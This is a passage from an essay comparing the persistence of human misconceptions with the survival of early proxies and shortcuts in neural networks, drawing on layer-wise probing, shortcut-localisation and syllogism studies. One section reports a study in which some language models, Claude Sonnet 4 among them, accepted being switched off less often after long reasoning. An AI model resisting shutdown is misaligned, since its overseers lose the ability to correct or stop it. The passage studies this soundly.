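One possible explanation is that written reasoning helps most when a task has a reliable procedure, as tasks in logic and probability do. Without one, a model may use the extra steps to elaborate on a bad idea. Reasoning can fail even when a procedure exists, and *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes models whose written steps ended up justifying the plausible answer to a syllogism. The correspondence with time pressure therefore holds only for some tasks and some models.

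### Stopping partway through the network

Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, looked for a quick first answer within a single pass. They gave 18 language models questions with a tempting wrong answer, such as Chicago for the capital of Illinois (which is Springfield) or fish for the category of a whale. At each layer they calculated

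log(probability of the correct answer) − log(probability of the tempting answer)

which is negative when the layer favours the tempting answer. On questions about capitals and animals, the models leaned more strongly towards the wrong answer partway through if it was a tempting one. They also took more layers to settle on the right answer. These measurements often helped to predict people's accuracy and response times on the same questions, beyond what the models' final outputs could predict.

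The pattern depended on model size. When recalling capitals, the smallest model favoured the tempting answer throughout, a medium-sized model favoured it at first and then switched to the right one, and the largest favoured the right answer throughout. For syllogisms, the temporary lean towards the wrong answer was no stronger when plausibility conflicted with logic. Bertolazzi and colleagues had found a clear effect on such syllogisms by removing written reasoning, so the two ways of reducing computation may not reveal the same thing.

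An intermediate layer may also give a simple answer just because it has little information. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) found in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* that the first layer's top guess in one Pythia model was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75 percent of the time. Later layers changed about 80 percent of these guesses. Guessing a common word such as "the" is sensible for a layer that has hardly begun to combine the words of a sentence, and it doesn't reveal an old theory.

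To connect this with early learning, researchers would have to show that what a network computes early in a pass is also what it learned early in training. *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (2021) provides part of the evidence, reporting that image networks tended to settle on a prediction in earlier layers for images they had learned to classify early in training. But this correlation across images does not show that the early layers contain a rule learned early in training.

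Shortcuts, at least, are not confined to a network's early layers. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) trained some layers of image networks on pictures with a misleading cue and other layers on pictures without it. No single group of layers accounted for the resulting errors. Shallow layers mainly picked up the cue, and deep layers mainly lost the features the network should have used. In the sound classifiers in *SpurAudio* (2026), misleading background noise had an effect from the first layer on, and the effect was largest at the end. Taking an answer from an early layer of such a network would not bring out its shortcut, because the shortcut is strongest in the final answer.

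### Inhibition and suppressing components

Some parts of a network lower the score of a wrong answer. The heads that Dahiya and Blondin found, for example, lower the score of a repeated name. This resembles inhibition, but it is often unclear what such a part suppresses. When a prompt states that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome and then asks where it is, some attention heads make the model more likely to answer "Paris". *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) sets out two explanations. The heads may suppress answers that the model treats as false, or they may suppress all copying from the prompt, even when the prompt is true. Only the first would be much like an adult holding back a particular misconception.

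Inhibition also seems to have after-effects in people, who are slower to use an idea they have just held back. A language model's weights normally stay fixed while it answers, so nothing carries over between separate conversations. An after-effect could appear only within a conversation, where the model can still use the earlier text.

### Does training confirm a proxy as daily life confirms a theory?

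The comparison holds more closely for ideas that are wrong but often useful. A person pushing a cart gets useful results from the idea that motion needs a continuing force, and a network gets useful results from a proxy whenever it agrees with the intended rule. Bertolazzi and colleagues suggest that this is how models come to confuse validity with plausibility. In most text that contains logical arguments, the valid ones also have true premises, so models are trained on few valid arguments with false premises. They have not tested the idea, but developers could do so by adding more of these arguments to the training text.

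People cannot change their evidence as easily as developers can change an AI system's training data. A physics student still has to push carts to keep them moving after the lesson. A developer can add as many cases as needed in which the proxy fails, and in the maze experiments this was often enough to make agents pursue the intended goal.

### Differences that limit the analogy

| People | AI systems | What follows |
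|---|---|---|
| The experiments concern beliefs | Many safety concerns are about goals | A belief that survives is not evidence that a goal will |
| Everyday life goes on rewarding intuitive physics | Training may penalise a proxy | Proxies should last mainly where later training never tests them |
| Unused theories may or may not fade | Weight decay can erase parts that no longer reduce errors | How long a proxy lasts depends partly on the engineers' choices |
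| Some expectations may be innate | Networks usually start with random weights | Some human theories may persist for reasons that networks lack |
| Nobody can copy an adult or compare the adult directly with the same person as a child | Researchers can copy a network, open it and retrain it | Researchers can test for a surviving proxy directly |

The difference between beliefs and goals matters most for the argument's conclusion. A person can believe that heavy things fall faster without wanting them to, and evidence that this belief returns when people are rushed does not show that an abandoned desire would. The little evidence from language models is mixed. Gema and colleagues asked models whether they would accept being switched off. The share of answers accepting shutdown fell from 60 percent without long reasoning to 47 percent with it for Claude Sonnet 4, rose slightly from 72 to 76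 percent for o3, and hardly changed for DeepSeek R1.

If Sonnet 4's reluctance came from human writing in its pretraining and its acceptance came from later training, then the older disposition appeared when the model thought more, whereas the analogy with people suggests it would appear when the model thought less. But this account of where the two dispositions came from is only a guess, and the models were again only choosing between written options.

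AI systems don't share people's innate expectations, which makes it harder to guess which proxies a system has. Infants seem to divide the world into objects from very early on, and the people in Beger and colleagues' study mostly described the puzzles in terms of objects and shapes. The models in that study wrote more about cells, rows and values, no doubt partly because they received the grids as numbers. Kraishan's models also reversed a human bias. A list of human misconceptions is therefore a poor guide to the mistakes an AI system will make.

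Researchers can also correct a network by changing its internal activity directly, whereas teachers have to work through lessons and practice. Bertolazzi and colleagues added a fixed pattern to the activity of one layer, which reduced the content effect from 0.35 to 0.07 in one of their two models and from 0.21 to 0.04 in the other, without retraining the models or having them write out their reasoning.

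### Predictions that could tell the views apart

On a plain replacement view, a system that has learned the intended solution no longer contains the early proxy. If the analogy is right and the proxy has survived, some tests should come out differently:

| Test of a finished system | If the early proxy survives | If later learning replaced it |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar inputs on which the proxy and the intended rule disagree, given to a system that does well on ordinary ones | Its mistakes match the answers of an early checkpoint | It makes few mistakes, or they do not match the checkpoint's answers |
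| Equally difficult problems with less computation | Accuracy falls most where the proxy misleads | Accuracy falls about equally on all of them |
| Removal of a part that counteracts the proxy | The old mistake returns | Any new mistakes do not favour the old answer |
| Brief training that rewards the proxy | The system learns it faster than a similar system that never used it | Both learn it equally fast |

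The bracket-reading networks that relied on the first symbol fit the first prediction. But a third explanation for good performance in training and proxy-like mistakes elsewhere is that the system never learned the intended rule. For example, a network that has only ever used grass to recognise cows has not learned any other rule in addition to that proxy.

To rule this out, researchers have to show that the same system can follow the intended rule when the proxy gives a different answer. The models that judged syllogisms pass this test, because once they could reason in writing, they mostly followed logic even when it conflicted with plausibility. But the evidence doesn't show how they judged syllogisms earlier in training. If checkpoints showed that they had judged by plausibility before they could follow the logic, their immediate answers would be much better evidence that an early solution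 had survived.
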